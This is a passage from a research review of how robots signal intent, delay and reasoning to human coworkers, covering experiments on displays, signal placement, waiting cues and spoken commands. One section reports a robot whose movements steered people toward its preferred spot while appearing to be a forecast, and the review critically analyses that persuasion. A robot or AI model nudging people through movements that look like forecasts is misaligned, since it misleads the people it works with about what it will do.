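During the first, error-free block, trust rose no more with the signals than without them. The display's only measured effect on trust was to lower it after the errors, even though it helped people predict the robot's movements. Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the signals had just failed twice. But the questionnaire measured trust in "the system" as a whole, so participants could not report that they distrusted the screen but still trusted the arm.

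A display can also accurately show a robot's mistaken estimate. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) asked 16 people to hand an 8-centimetre cube to a robot arm. A headset showed them a wireframe cube where the robot estimated the real one to be, and a faint gripper in the position of the planned grasp. The display therefore showed both the robot's inference and its intent. In half the conditions, the experimenters shifted the robot's estimate by about 10 centimetres and tilted it, so the person had to move the cube to where the gripper was going.

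When the robot located the cube correctly, four attempts failed with the pictures and four without. When its estimate was wrong, four failed with the pictures and ten without. Each of the four conditions also had 48 successful handovers, so the failure rate when the robot was wrong was 8% with the pictures and 17% without. Theory predicts this pattern, since people had more to learn from the display when the robot was wrong. But the numbers are small, and a simple chi-square test that treats every attempt as independent gives a *p* of about .13, so the difference could be due to chance.

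The ratings are stronger evidence. With the pictures, average trust rose from 3.1 to 3.9 out of 5 (*p* = .001), and understanding of the robot's goals rose from 3.6 to 4.5 (*p* = .017). People also felt safer, but their ratings of fluency did not improve significantly. Everyone wore the headset even when it showed nothing, so its discomfort or novelty can't explain these differences. Newbury and colleagues concluded that the pictures improved safety and fluency more when the robot made errors, but they found no significant interaction between pictures and errors for any of the ratings.

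These two experiments suggest that the kind of mistake people see matters a great deal. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch's screen showed the wrong destination for an arm that was working correctly, and trust fell sharply. The headset correctly showed where the arm was going even when the arm was making a mistake, and people trusted the robot more than they did without the headset. In the block task, a line from the gripper to a triangle lets a builder who wants a bridge see that the arm is heading for the wrong block. If the line led to the bridge while the arm was heading for the triangle, she could get hurt. Designers can make a false line less likely by generating it from the same plan that drives the motors.

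### Where to put the signal

People should notice a signal near their hands more easily than one on a robot's head, because they are already looking at their hands. *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces* (LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues, 2021) tested this at a real shared table. The 84 participants sorted coloured blocks while a two-armed robot sorted its own blocks on the same surface. The robot signalled which arm it was about to move, but not where the arm would go.

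Three of the signals used light: eyes on the robot's screen, lights on its arm, and a bracelet of lights near its gripper. The other three were movements: turning its head, twitching its forearm, and opening and closing its gripper. Twelve people worked with each signal and another twelve with none. The robot without a signal paused for a similar time before moving, so that any difference would come from the signal, not the delay.

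A signal's distance from the table made hardly any difference to how well people noticed it. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.1 for the two signals on the head, 4.8 for those on the arm and 4.9 for those near or on the gripper, compared with 2.9 without a signal. It seems to have mattered more whether people could tell the signal apart from the robot's ordinary work. The bracelet scored highest, at 5.8, and participants were also best at marking its location on a picture. The gripper signal scored only 4.0, probably because the gripper also opened and closed whenever the robot handled a block.

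Even so, people who had the gripper signal gave the highest ratings for comfort and for understanding what the robot was doing. LeMasurier and colleagues suggest that many of them never recognised it as a signal and found the robot's behaviour normal. High ratings are therefore hard to interpret, as they can result from people not noticing the signal.

One result suggests that the position of the lights can affect comfort. People were significantly more comfortable with the light bracelet near the gripper (5.9 out of 7) than with the lights further up the arm (4.4). Both were blue and came on just before the arm moved. However, the bracelet was an added strip and the arm lights came with the robot, so a difference in brightness or visibility could also explain the result.

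None of this made the work measurably faster. How well people noticed the signal and understood the robot explained almost none of the variation in task time. This may be partly because they could predict the robot in other ways. Seventeen participants said they had worked out its moves from the rules of the task, such as the rule that it sorted only orange and yellow blocks.

Workload was lower with signals, but not significantly. It averaged 41 out of 100 without a signal, 37 with light and 30 with movement. The gap between no signal and the forearm twitch was about 15 points, but with 12 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 31, so the true benefit could be zero or very large. This was the largest of the six gaps, so it probably overstates the benefit. However, the experiment was too small to show that the signals made no difference.

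In *What Is the Robot Thinking?*, Billmers (2017) compared positions for the feedback on a larger scale, in a work area around a 375-kilogram industrial arm. Participants did a simulated manufacturing job with coloured displays on the floor, coloured lights on the arm, a screen showing a live simulation, or no feedback. Sensors tracked the participant and the arm, and the arm stopped if the participant got in its way.

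Feedback cut the average time people spent blocking the robot by at least 12%. They cleared blockages about 20% faster with the floor display than with the other two kinds of feedback, while the lights on the arm helped them avoid causing blockages. A worker watching the arm is likely to see a light on it before she gets too close, but once she has stopped the robot she needs to know where to move, which may be easier to read from the floor. However, the displays differed in both content and position, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

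Billmers's study is also closer to the full claim than most experiments on intent, because all three displays showed whether the robot was running, blocked or waiting for the person to finish something. The arm looks equally still when it is blocked and when it is waiting, but the person has to move out of its way in the first case and get on with their own step in the second. The 12% reduction doesn't show how much of the benefit came from this status signal rather than from the other information, such as where the robot might move.

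To separate the effect of where information appears from the effect of what it contains, experimenters have to present the same information in two places. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) did this with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room. The robot scanned tables to find where a person was needed, and the person followed it to solve word puzzles there. Fifteen people used a phone map that showed the robot's position, its path for the next 4.5 metres and the progress of each scan. Another fifteen saw the same information overlaid on the room through a headset, with a small map in the corner. The phone group also wore the headset, but without the overlays.

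Three times during the task, the experimenters froze the robot, blanked the headset display and asked questions about the robot and the surroundings. The overlays helped people perceive the robot. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with overlays knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with seven of the 15 with the phone. But the overlays did not help people understand what the robot was doing or anticipate where it would go next, even though both groups were shown its path. They also did not improve awareness of hazards, such as a toy car crossing the person's route.

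Eye tracking suggests why. Both groups spent only about 30% of their fixation time on the physical room. The phone group spent 65% on the screen, while the headset group spent 35% on the small map and 28% on the overlays. People with overlays tended to feel less drawn away from their surroundings, but they were no better at noticing what was happening there. If this carries over to the block task, a line drawn across the table could hold the builder's attention just as a screen would, and she might still miss the wobbling pillar. Qu and colleagues had no group without a display, so their study can't show whether either version was better than just watching the robot.

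### Signals people like and signals that help

A person who knows which way a robot will move may still not know whether it will stop for her. In LeMasurier and colleagues' study, 19 of the 84 participants believed that the robot sensed them and worked around them, which it did not. Thirteen of these 19 also said that they had to work around the robot. Believing that a robot senses people could be dangerous with a stronger machine, and a light that signals the next movement doesn't correct that belief.

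In *Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays*, Ibrahim, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2025) used a light strip on a robot arm to show whether the arm would stop for a hand in its path. The strip turned green if the arm would stop and red if it would not, before each movement, and kept that colour until the movement ended. Eighteen people assembled blocks beside the arm in three rounds, one with the lights alone and two with an animated face on a tablet as well. In one of the rounds with the face, it turned watchful or angry when a hand came into the arm's path. In the other, the background behind the face also took on the colour of the light before the arm moved.

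| Average result | Lights only | Lights and reacting face | Lights and face with advance colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating collisions, out of 9 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Clarity of intent, out of 9 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Interactivity, out of 9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Time for ten blocks | 110.8 s | 114.7 s | 113.1 s |

The only significant difference was that people rated the robot with the reacting face as more interactive than the one with lights alone. They were no faster with the face and felt no better able to anticipate a collision. The higher ratings for clarity might have reached significance in a larger group, but the face mostly repeated information that people could already get from the light.

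The experiment can't show whether the lights helped, because every round had them. With lights alone, people's hands spent about 1.0 seconds in the arm's path when the light was green and 0.5 seconds when it was red. People seem to have heeded the colour, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test the difference. It could also have arisen because the arm stopped for hands when the light was green, and so stayed near them for longer. Nobody collided with the arm in any round, so the experiment can't show whether a better signal would prevent collisions.

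The display's position was an issue here as well. In pilot trials, the researchers mounted the tablet at roughly head height, but it was outside people's main field of view while they worked, so the researchers moved it down to the table. Even then, one participant reported having "barely paid attention" to the robot and having stayed where a collision was impossible.

*Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ratings and speed moved in opposite directions. Thirty people each carried an object towards one of four places in a room, where a wheeled robot with a humanoid torso came to meet them. One version of the robot drove towards the person's current position. A second drove towards the position its software predicted the person would reach in two and a half seconds. The third sometimes drove towards a different meeting place, to suggest that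 the person go there instead.

People rated the third robot significantly higher than the first for contributing to fluency and for doing the right thing at the right time, but its trials took an average of 8.3 seconds longer. Participants apparently didn't mind, since the median rating for the robot's speed was the same for all three versions. Which robot seems the better partner therefore depends on whether an experiment uses questionnaires or trial times.

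Eyes on a robot may have a similar effect when they make it look friendlier. Fundação Bial's *do eyes on robots matter* summarises a 2023 experiment in which people reported marginally higher trust in cobots with eyes but finished their tasks faster with the same type of cobot without eyes. Their pupils were also larger with the eyeless robots, which according to the summary is a sign of more comfortable cooperation. However, pupils also widen with mental effort, so their size alone doesn't show that people were more comfortable.

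The results for ratings and performance compare as follows.

| Study | What people reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| *Mixed-Reality (MR) Enhanced Human–Robot Collaboration* | Highest comfort with the full-arm animation | Wasted no less time than with coloured parts (difference not significant) |
| Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) | No extra trust from signals before the errors | Predicted sooner with eyes |
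| Newbury and colleagues | More trust and better understanding | Fewer failed grasps, but only when the robot erred |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | Noticed both light and movement signals | Noticing did not predict task time |
| Qu and colleagues | Felt less distracted with overlays | Noticed no more of their surroundings |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Robot with a face more interactive | No faster |
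| Bo and colleagues | Robot that made suggestions more fluent | Took 8.3 seconds longer |

Only Newbury and colleagues compared a display with no display in a balanced order and found both better ratings and better performance, and the evidence for better performance was just six fewer failures. Ratings of comfort or fluency are therefore a poor guide to whether an intent display reduces errors or saves time. Comfort may still matter in its own right, because a worker who spends eight hours a day beside a robot has good reason to prefer one she likes, even if it is no faster.

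### Informing people and steering them

The robot that made suggestions raises a further difficulty, because its movements did more than inform people. When a person seemed to be heading for one place and another was nearer to the robot, its software chose a point to drive towards by mixing the two:

target = γ × (place nearest the robot) + (1 − γ) × (place the person seems to be heading for)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the directions in which the robot and the person are heading. Suppose the place where the robot expects the person is 2 metres from the place it prefers, and γ is 0.7. The robot then drives towards a point between them, 1.4 metres from the expected place and 0.6 metres from the preferred one. Neither the robot nor the person intends to meet at this point, but the robot drives towards it so that the person will notice its preference and change course.

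The robot often redirected people through its movements, without speaking. Bo and colleagues report that in 54% of the relevant trials, people who had set out for one of the outer places switched to one closer to the robot. In another 30%, the robot gave way and went to the place the person had been heading for. In the remaining 16%, it slowed down and asked the person to choose. One participant first thought that the robot was going to the wrong place, then realised that "it was guiding me by its movements".

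A projected path normally works as a forecast. The builder sees that the arm will swing to the left and moves her hand to the right. The movement this robot showed was closer to an offer, since the robot would go somewhere else if she held her course. A person who took it for a forecast would have been wrong about what the robot would do, and might have changed her plan for no reason. Her user uncertainty would have fallen, but only because she falsely believed the robot's path was fixed. If she then gave way, the robot would go where she expected, and she would never discover her mistake.

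The steering also did not necessarily benefit the person, because the robot's software treated the place nearest to the robot as the best one. The trials took longer, so the suggestions did not save the pair time overall. People lost little by switching in this experiment, because they had no personal reason to prefer one spot on a laboratory floor. But a builder cares which block she uses. If the arm leaned towards a short bridge within easy reach and she changed her design to suit it, the work might look smooth and she might rate it as fluent, even though she had built a different tower from the one she wanted.

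Other intent displays can put pressure on people too. Ibrahim and colleagues' angry face appeared when someone's hand was in the way of an arm that would not stop, and amounted to a demand to move. There is no sign that it worked, since with the red light, hands spent an average of 0.68 seconds in the arm's path when the face could react and 0.51 seconds when there was no face, and the difference was not significant. The coloured parts in the plane-building task also changed what people chose, but by accurately showing which parts the robot was going to take, so that people could work out the best choice for themselves.

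Persuasion is not always harmful. A robot that can see a blocked route may have good reason to suggest another, and movement is quicker than speech. But if people can't tell a persuasive movement from a forecast, they will probably respond to it less once they understand it. If the builder discovers that the arm yields whenever she carries on, she has little reason to respond to its movements, including those that warn of a real collision. CommPlan, the system that chose when to speak in a mock kitchen, avoided part of this problem by making requests in words and by penalizing announcements that the robot failed to carry out.

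Experimenters could ask two extra questions to find out whether a signal informs a person or just steers her. Before the robot signals, they could ask what she intends to do. After the signal, they could ask what she thinks the robot will do if she carries on with her plan. The signal has informed her if she answers the second question correctly and changes her plan anyway, but it has misled her if she changes her plan because she wrongly believes that the robot won't give way, even if the handover looks fluent.

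## Experiments on waiting while a robot decides

An intent display has nothing to show until a robot has chosen its action, so it can't help a person waiting for that choice. Several researchers have studied this wait by making a robot or an animated character pause before it answered or acted. Some tested whether a progress bar, a spoken "um" or a thinking gesture made the pause easier to understand or tolerate.

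### What people infer from a silent pause

People may take a robot's pause as a sign that it is thinking, but they may also judge the robot less favourably for it. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), pauses in a robot's movement made it seem less competent and less confident. Participants commented that the robot looked as if it was planning, unsure about something or trying to locate something.

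A longer silence suggests a fault. In *Robot Feedback Design for Response Delay*, Kang, Nam and Kwak (2023) had a robot arm do nothing for ten seconds after a request. Most participants didn't realise it was processing. They asked the experimenter whether they should repeat themselves, or said things like "I think the robot is broken."

Hesitation can also sound like a refusal. *To 'errr' is robot* (Chen and Yao, 2025) points out that if a friend says "um" when invited to a party, people sometimes hear a no. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a wait of about five seconds could count as a negative answer.

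The outcome after a pause also affects how reliable a robot seems. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 online participants a film of a robot arm and asked them to bet on either its next attempt or a coin toss. When the arm froze for 15 seconds and gave up, its perceived reliability fell by 2.5 points on a scale from −5 to 5. When it froze and then succeeded, its perceived reliability rose by 1.6 points, similar to the 1.3-point rise when it succeeded without freezing. The pause alone apparently did no lasting harm to perceived reliability. But these participants knew the outcome before they bet, whereas a builder beside a still arm has to decide what to do during the pause.

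How soon she should suspect a fault depends on how long the arm usually takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the arm has failed in 5% of pauses and is thinking in the rest, and that half of the remaining thinking pauses end in every *h* seconds. After *t* seconds of silence, the chance that it has failed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 2^(−*t*/*h*))

| Silence so far | Chance of failure, quick arm (*h* = 2 s) | Chance of failure, slow arm (*h* = 5 s) |
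|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10% | 6% |
| 5 s | 23% | 10% |
| 10 s | 63% | 17% |

Ten seconds of silence is good evidence of a fault in a robot arm that usually responds quickly, but weak evidence in a slow one. A light that stays on only while the planning software is running would immediately show a coworker whether the arm was still working, but an animation that loops regardless would keep playing after a crash. Experimenters have mostly tested signals on pauses that end as planned, so their results can't show whether people could tell a working robot from a broken one.

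### A progress bar and a tapping hand

Kang and colleagues compared two signals with silence. In the first, a strip of lights on the arm filled up over the ten-second wait while the robot beeped. In the second, the arm tapped its fingers on the table and said "um". They had watched ten people solve riddles and chose tapping because it was the most common thing people did while thinking.

The 36 participants in the first experiment spoke to the arm through a monitor, and the experimenter played a video of its response. One group told the arm to put a can in a named box. The other group asked it a reasoning question with three possible answers, and it had to put the can in the box that matched the right answer. Participants in both groups tried all three versions.

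| Average rating (higher is better) | Progress bar | Tapping and "um" | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the robot's state | 5.30 | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| How short the wait felt | 4.22 | 3.19 | 3.20 |
| Quality of service | 5.44 | 4.56 | 4.55 |

The progress bar scored significantly higher than both alternatives on all three measures, while the tapping hand was not significantly better than silence on any of them. The tapping did especially badly when the request was simple. People who had named the box rated their understanding at 3.9 with the tapping and 5.1 with the bar. With the reasoning question, the two signals did not differ significantly. Kang and colleagues suggest that people saw no reason for a robot to think about where to put a can, so the tapping looked like reluctance. A builder might react the same way if the arm tapped its fingers before fetching a bridge, because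 she can't see how much computation a simple reach takes.

Kang and colleagues argue that the bar improved ratings of the service by making the wait feel shorter. That is plausible, but in their analysis the link between the type of signal and how long the wait felt was only marginally significant (*p* < .1). People may have liked the bar simply because it reassured them that the arm had received their request.

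In a second experiment, 36 other people chatted with the same arm about the weather, and the tapping did much better than in the first. The wait felt significantly shorter with either signal than with silence, and only the tapping significantly improved people's understanding of the robot's state. The two signals did not differ significantly. These results are less reliable, because the reported degrees of freedom (53) don't fit 36 people who each rated three versions.

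The first experiment is nonetheless some of the most direct evidence on stage displays, because it compared a signal with no signal while the robot was supposedly deciding. Its two main weaknesses are that participants rated their own understanding instead of predicting when the arm would move, and that the bar was always accurate because every wait lasted exactly ten seconds. The time a real arm needs to find a clear path may be unpredictable, and a bar that stalls near the end could be worse than no bar.

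### Announced waits and trust

In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2023) also studied a robot that signalled its state while people waited. They varied the length of the wait but not whether the robot showed its state.

In the face-to-face experiment, a talking robot called Sota sat in front of each participant. Its eyes turned yellow for three seconds while it looked at a photograph of a face. It then announced how long it would need to name the emotion, for example "the answer time is 4 seconds", and the participant chose which of them would answer. If the participant chose the robot, its eyes stayed green until it moved to tap its answer into a tablet. The announced waits ranged from 1 to 20 seconds.

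When the wait was longer, the 17 students whose data the researchers analysed trusted the robot less (β = −.26, *p* = .02) and relied on it less, letting it answer less often (β = −.39, *p* < .01). A β of −.26 means that trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower when the wait was one standard deviation longer. The effects were much larger (−.73 for trust and −.72 for reliance) in an earlier online version, in which 100 people worked with a partner presented as an AI program, a robot or a human.

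Both analyses used group averages, which hide most of the variation between individuals. Even so, in the face-to-face experiment, the length of the wait accounted for only 7% of the variation in trust and 15% of the variation in reliance.

Sota announced its wait and changed its eye colour in the same way in every trial, so the experiment can't show whether either signal helped. It does show that telling people how long they will wait doesn't remove the negative effect of a long wait. To measure the effect of the announcement, experimenters would have to compare, for example, an announced ten-second wait with an unannounced one.

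The loss of trust also had little to do with how good the robot was, because the waits were random and participants never saw the robot's answers. They may have taken over some questions because it was quicker. Maehigashi and Yamada suggest that designers could lengthen waits for people who trust a robot too much. But a random delay lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike, so this would improve trust calibration only if the longer waits came before the less reliable answers, as they did at the packing station where an arm hovered for longer when it was less confident.

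Longer waits can even improve people's opinion of an answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a text chatbot that started to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated its replies less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Participants mostly attributed the delay to deliberation, though some found the long waits frustrating or began to doubt the system's reliability. They had asked for advice or a piece of writing, which they might expect to take some thought, and they could read the result. Sota's partners, by contrast, were waiting for a one-word answer they could have given themselves.

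### Thinking gestures, filler words and spinners

Many experiments on delay combine several signals, such as a gesture and a spoken filler, so it is hard to tell which one works. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) tested them separately. Eighteen people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked in a virtual café to an animated character that ran on a large language model. During the two seconds or so before each reply, the character stood idle, said something like "hmm" or "let me see", made a thinking gesture, or had a loading spinner above its head.

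| Average rating, out of 5 | Gesture | Filler words | Spinner | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed alive | 4.22 | 3.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 |
| Seemed human | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Wait was distracting | 1.89 | 2.78 | 2.67 | not reported |

People rated the character as significantly more alive with gestures than with filler words or the spinner, and as significantly more human than with the spinner. They also found the gestures less distracting than either alternative. Arora and colleagues conclude that spinners harm the impression of a human partner. But no comparison with the silent version remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the experiment doesn't show that spinners are worse than no signal or that gestures are better than no signal.

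The short wait may explain this. Maslych and colleagues had 54 people talk with virtual characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. A thinking gesture and a spoken filler made the response seem significantly faster than silence did at 4 and 6.5 seconds, but not at 1.5. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect at any delay. Even the gesture and filler did not significantly improve ratings of competence, engagement or discomfort.

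Progress bars did no better in virtual reality. In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people interviewed virtual job applicants who took 2, 4 or 8 seconds to answer. A bar on the applicant's badge or in a thought bubble filled up until the answer came. People still rated the response time as more appropriate when the applicant showed thinking behaviour instead, and two thirds preferred it. The bars also drew their eyes away from the applicant's face.

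These results seem to contradict the experiment with the can, where the bar did best. One of the gestures used in the café was tapping fingers on a table, which had made an arm seem reluctant. The most likely explanation is that people want different things from a conversation partner and from a machine carrying out an order. A spinner spoils the illusion of talking to a person, which a cobot arm doesn't create.

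A progress bar can also be more useful than a thinking gesture because it shows how much time remains. If the builder sees that she has ten seconds, she can place another pillar before the arm moves. None of the virtual-reality studies gave people anything else to do during the wait, so this advantage could not affect the results.

### Robots that run large models

Delay matters more as robots come to rely on large models. A talking robot typically transcribes speech, generates a reply and converts it to speech, and each step takes time. The system that Maslych and colleagues ran on their own computer took about 1.5 seconds in total, and the online model in the café took 1.5 to 4 seconds, depending on the network. By comparison, Arora and colleagues cite an average gap of about a quarter of a second between speakers in English conversation. Models that reason at length before answering are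 slower, and Tan and colleagues chose their 20-second delay partly to represent them.

Such delays are also hard to predict. A reply may depend on the last words of a request, so the robot can't always start early, and a busy network can slow it down at any time. In the invented example of the quick and slow arms, the chance that ten seconds of silence meant a fault was 63% for the quick arm and 17% for the slow one. People can therefore infer less from silence when a robot has a slow, variable model, and an accurate countdown is harder to provide. Google's recent robot model can plan the next action during the current movement, which should remove some of the pauses.

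A robot can also say something straight away. Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026) tested this in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* with a small humanoid that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Without a filler, the robot began its answer after 2.45 seconds on average. With a fixed filler such as "I see", it first spoke after 0.94 seconds, then paused for 0.74 seconds before the answer. A third version used a language model to prepare a short remark suited to the request, often before the visitor had finished speaking. It first spoke after 1.15 seconds, then paused for 0.43 seconds before the answer.

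The fillers did more to break the silence than to shorten the wait. With the fixed filler, the answer came after 1.68 seconds (0.94 + 0.74) plus the time it took to say the filler, which may be little sooner than with no filler. Visitors' ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, but with 30 questionnaires for each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Twenty of the 251 tailored remarks also went wrong. When one visitor asked where a particular clothes shop was, the robot asked whether they were looking for something. A filler may also contradict the answer that follows. *PACE* (2026) describes a system for choosing when a robot should use fillers. It treats such contradictions as a greater problem for robots than for other dialogue systems, because people may regard a robot in the room as an authority.

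The earlier a robot speaks in its decision process, the less it can safely say about the outcome. If the arm said "bridge coming" and then couldn't reach one, the builder would be worse off than if it had stayed silent. Okafuji and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting the early remarks to ten Japanese characters and ruling out definitive statements of fact and strong agreement. But such noncommittal remarks tell the listener little beyond the fact that the robot has heard her.

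### Waiting beside a moving arm

Almost all of the people in these experiments were talking, typing or watching a screen, with no robot arm about to move through their workspace. If they guessed wrong about what the robot was doing, they lost a few seconds or became a little impatient. The builder could mistake a planning pause for a breakdown and put her hand in the arm's path. Ratings of how human or how quick a robot seems don't show whether a signal would stop her from doing that.

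Two studies come closer to a shared physical workspace, but they varied the robot's timing rather than a display of its state. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking*, people played noughts and crosses with a humanoid robot whose hand sometimes stopped above the board for 4 or 10 seconds before it placed a ball. The researchers expected people to take the shorter stop as a thinking pause and to look away during the longer one. In *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character*, people took objects from a bear-like robot and preferred it to react at about human speed.

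Even a signal that people understand can lead them to interfere with the robot. Pelikan and Hofstetter (2023), in *Managing Delays in Human-Robot Interaction*, analysed videos of families at home with Cozmo, a toy robot that was trying to scan their faces. The families recognised the delay from its sounds and movements, but the same signals encouraged them to act in ways that disrupted the scan. At the block table, a light that means "still looking" could similarly lead the builder to lean in to help, blocking the arm's camera and making the wait longer.

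## Experiments with virtual, filmed and simulated robots

Researchers often test robots' signals on people who never come near a robot. Participants wear a virtual-reality headset, watch a film or an animation, or use a web page to work with a robot that exists only in software. This costs less than a laboratory experiment, so it allows larger samples. Several virtual and online experiments have had more than 120 participants, far more than any shared-table experiment on inference displays. Experimenters can also control exactly what the robot does and let it fail in ways that would be unacceptable with a real machine. In one online experiment, a simulated robot with a faulty camera told its partners that buildings were safe when gunmen were inside.

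These experiments remove most of the physical risk and divided attention of a shared workspace. The builder has to steady a pillar while an arm swings past her, whereas participants at a computer know the robot can't hit them and often have little to do except read its message. They may notice signals they would miss beside a real robot, and they can trust the robot without risking an injury.

Studies that ran the same task with real and virtual robots differ on how much the medium matters. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich, 2024), 29 people placed parts alongside a robot arm, either in a laboratory or in a web browser. The two groups made similar assembly decisions and perceived the situation similarly. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to slow people down with a traffic light, because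 dragging a part with a mouse was faster than lifting it. With only 29 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. *Virtual reality check* (2023) compared a real service robot with the same robot in virtual reality and on a screen, and found no evidence that the medium changed trust or engagement.

*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that the medium did matter. Twenty-eight people guarded computer servers with the help of patrolling robots, either on foot on a university campus or in an on-screen copy of it. Workload differed significantly between the two groups, and interviews suggested that the groups also differed in their strategies, their ideas of how the robots worked and the type of trust they had in them. Dallas and colleagues cite an earlier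 assembly-line comparison in which people completed more tasks in the real setting and felt more need to adapt their behaviour.

Even a real robot is unfamiliar to most participants. *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (2021) cites a survey in which 85% of EU citizens had never used a robot, so people may judge any robot partly by what they have seen in films. Researchers can check the result of a video experiment by repeating it with a real robot where the video was shot, as *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) did. A hidden researcher steered the robot so that it behaved as it had in the video.

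### Carrying a table with a robot that talks

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) compared a robot that told its partner what to do with one that told the partner something about itself. A person and a mobile robot called HERB had to carry a table out of a room. They could turn the table so that HERB faced either the door or the room. Facing the door was better because HERB's forward-facing sensor could then detect the exit. Newcomers didn't know this and might start turning the table the wrong way.

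The participants were online workers, paid 50 cents each, who clicked a button to turn the table clockwise or anticlockwise and then watched a video clip of the result. If they and HERB chose opposite directions, the table didn't move. Pictures on the screen showed HERB speaking. The researchers made the worse direction look closer and excluded anyone who preferred HERB's direction from the start. They also removed incomplete responses and people who failed an attention check, which left 151 of the 200 recruits.

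Like CommPlan, HERB's software treats speaking as one more action to choose from. It estimates its partner's adaptability, α, which is the probability that she will switch to the robot's direction after a silent disagreement, and her compliance, *c*, which is the probability that she will switch after a spoken command. Each can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The software starts with probabilities for these values learned from earlier participants and revises them after every move.

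Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot starts by giving the five values of α equal weight, for an average of 0.5. If she then insists on her own direction, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by 1 − α, the chance that someone with that adaptability would insist. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the average falls to 0.25.

HERB earns 20 points for the better direction and 15 for the worse one, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. If it gives in now, it gets 15 points. If it silently insists once more, and gives in only if she still refuses, it can expect

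0.9 × [20α + 15(1 − α)] = 13.5 + 4.5α

This is more than 15 only if α is above one third. With α estimated at 0.25, another silent disagreement isn't worth the delay, but a command is still worth trying if HERB estimates the chance that she will obey it at more than one third. The real planner looks further ahead than this calculation. If she ignores commands as well, HERB turns the table her way, which the designers expected to preserve her trust.

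HERB could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task." This statement does not reveal HERB's preferred direction of turning. The model includes the assumption that hearing it makes a person more adaptable. An earlier study supported that assumption, but its participants all heard the statement in their second round, so practice may explain some of the change.

The main experiment compared silence, the statement and a command. Two follow-ups then tried other wordings on 52 new people each.

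| What HERB could say | People who switched to its direction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command worked significantly better than silence or the original statement, which did not differ significantly from each other. These percentages probably understate the effect of HERB's words on those who heard them, because people who switched after one silent disagreement never heard it speak.

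In the first follow-up, Nikolaidis and colleagues removed "I think" to make HERB sound more assertive. The rise from 79% to 90% was not significant. Based on the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to 25 percentage points, so the assertive wording may have helped a lot or not at all. The concrete reason in the second follow-up did significantly better than the original statement (*p* = .024), but its 94% was only slightly above the 90% for the assertive wording. Both follow-ups reused the original group for comparison, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the old and new wordings.

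The effect on trust is less clear than the effect on behaviour. Participants rated their agreement with "The robot is trustworthy" on a five-point scale, and the researchers tested whether average ratings were within half a point of each other. Ratings with commands and with silence passed this equivalence test, but ratings with the original statement and with silence did not. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe this as a loss of trust, but failing the test does not show that trust fell. For example, ratings would fail if the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.6 points lower to 0.1 points higher, a range that includes no drop at all. The concrete reason seemed to raise trust compared with the original statement, but not significantly (*p* = .095).

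Participants' comments are better evidence that the statement caused trouble. One wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether the robot's makers had programmed it to oppose people. With the bolder wording, several people still treated the claim as HERB's opinion, and one said that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it". One participant who was given the concrete reason said they had preferred the other direction only until they learned about the camera. Some people who received commands came up with their own reason, such as that HERB wanted to see the doorway.

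Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people doubted the claim because they couldn't check it. They contrast it with the explanations given by cars in other research, where a driver who hears of an obstacle ahead can look at the road. Similarly, the builder at the block table couldn't check whether the arm knew which piece was best, but if it said that a pillar was hiding the triangle from its camera, she could look and then move the pillar.

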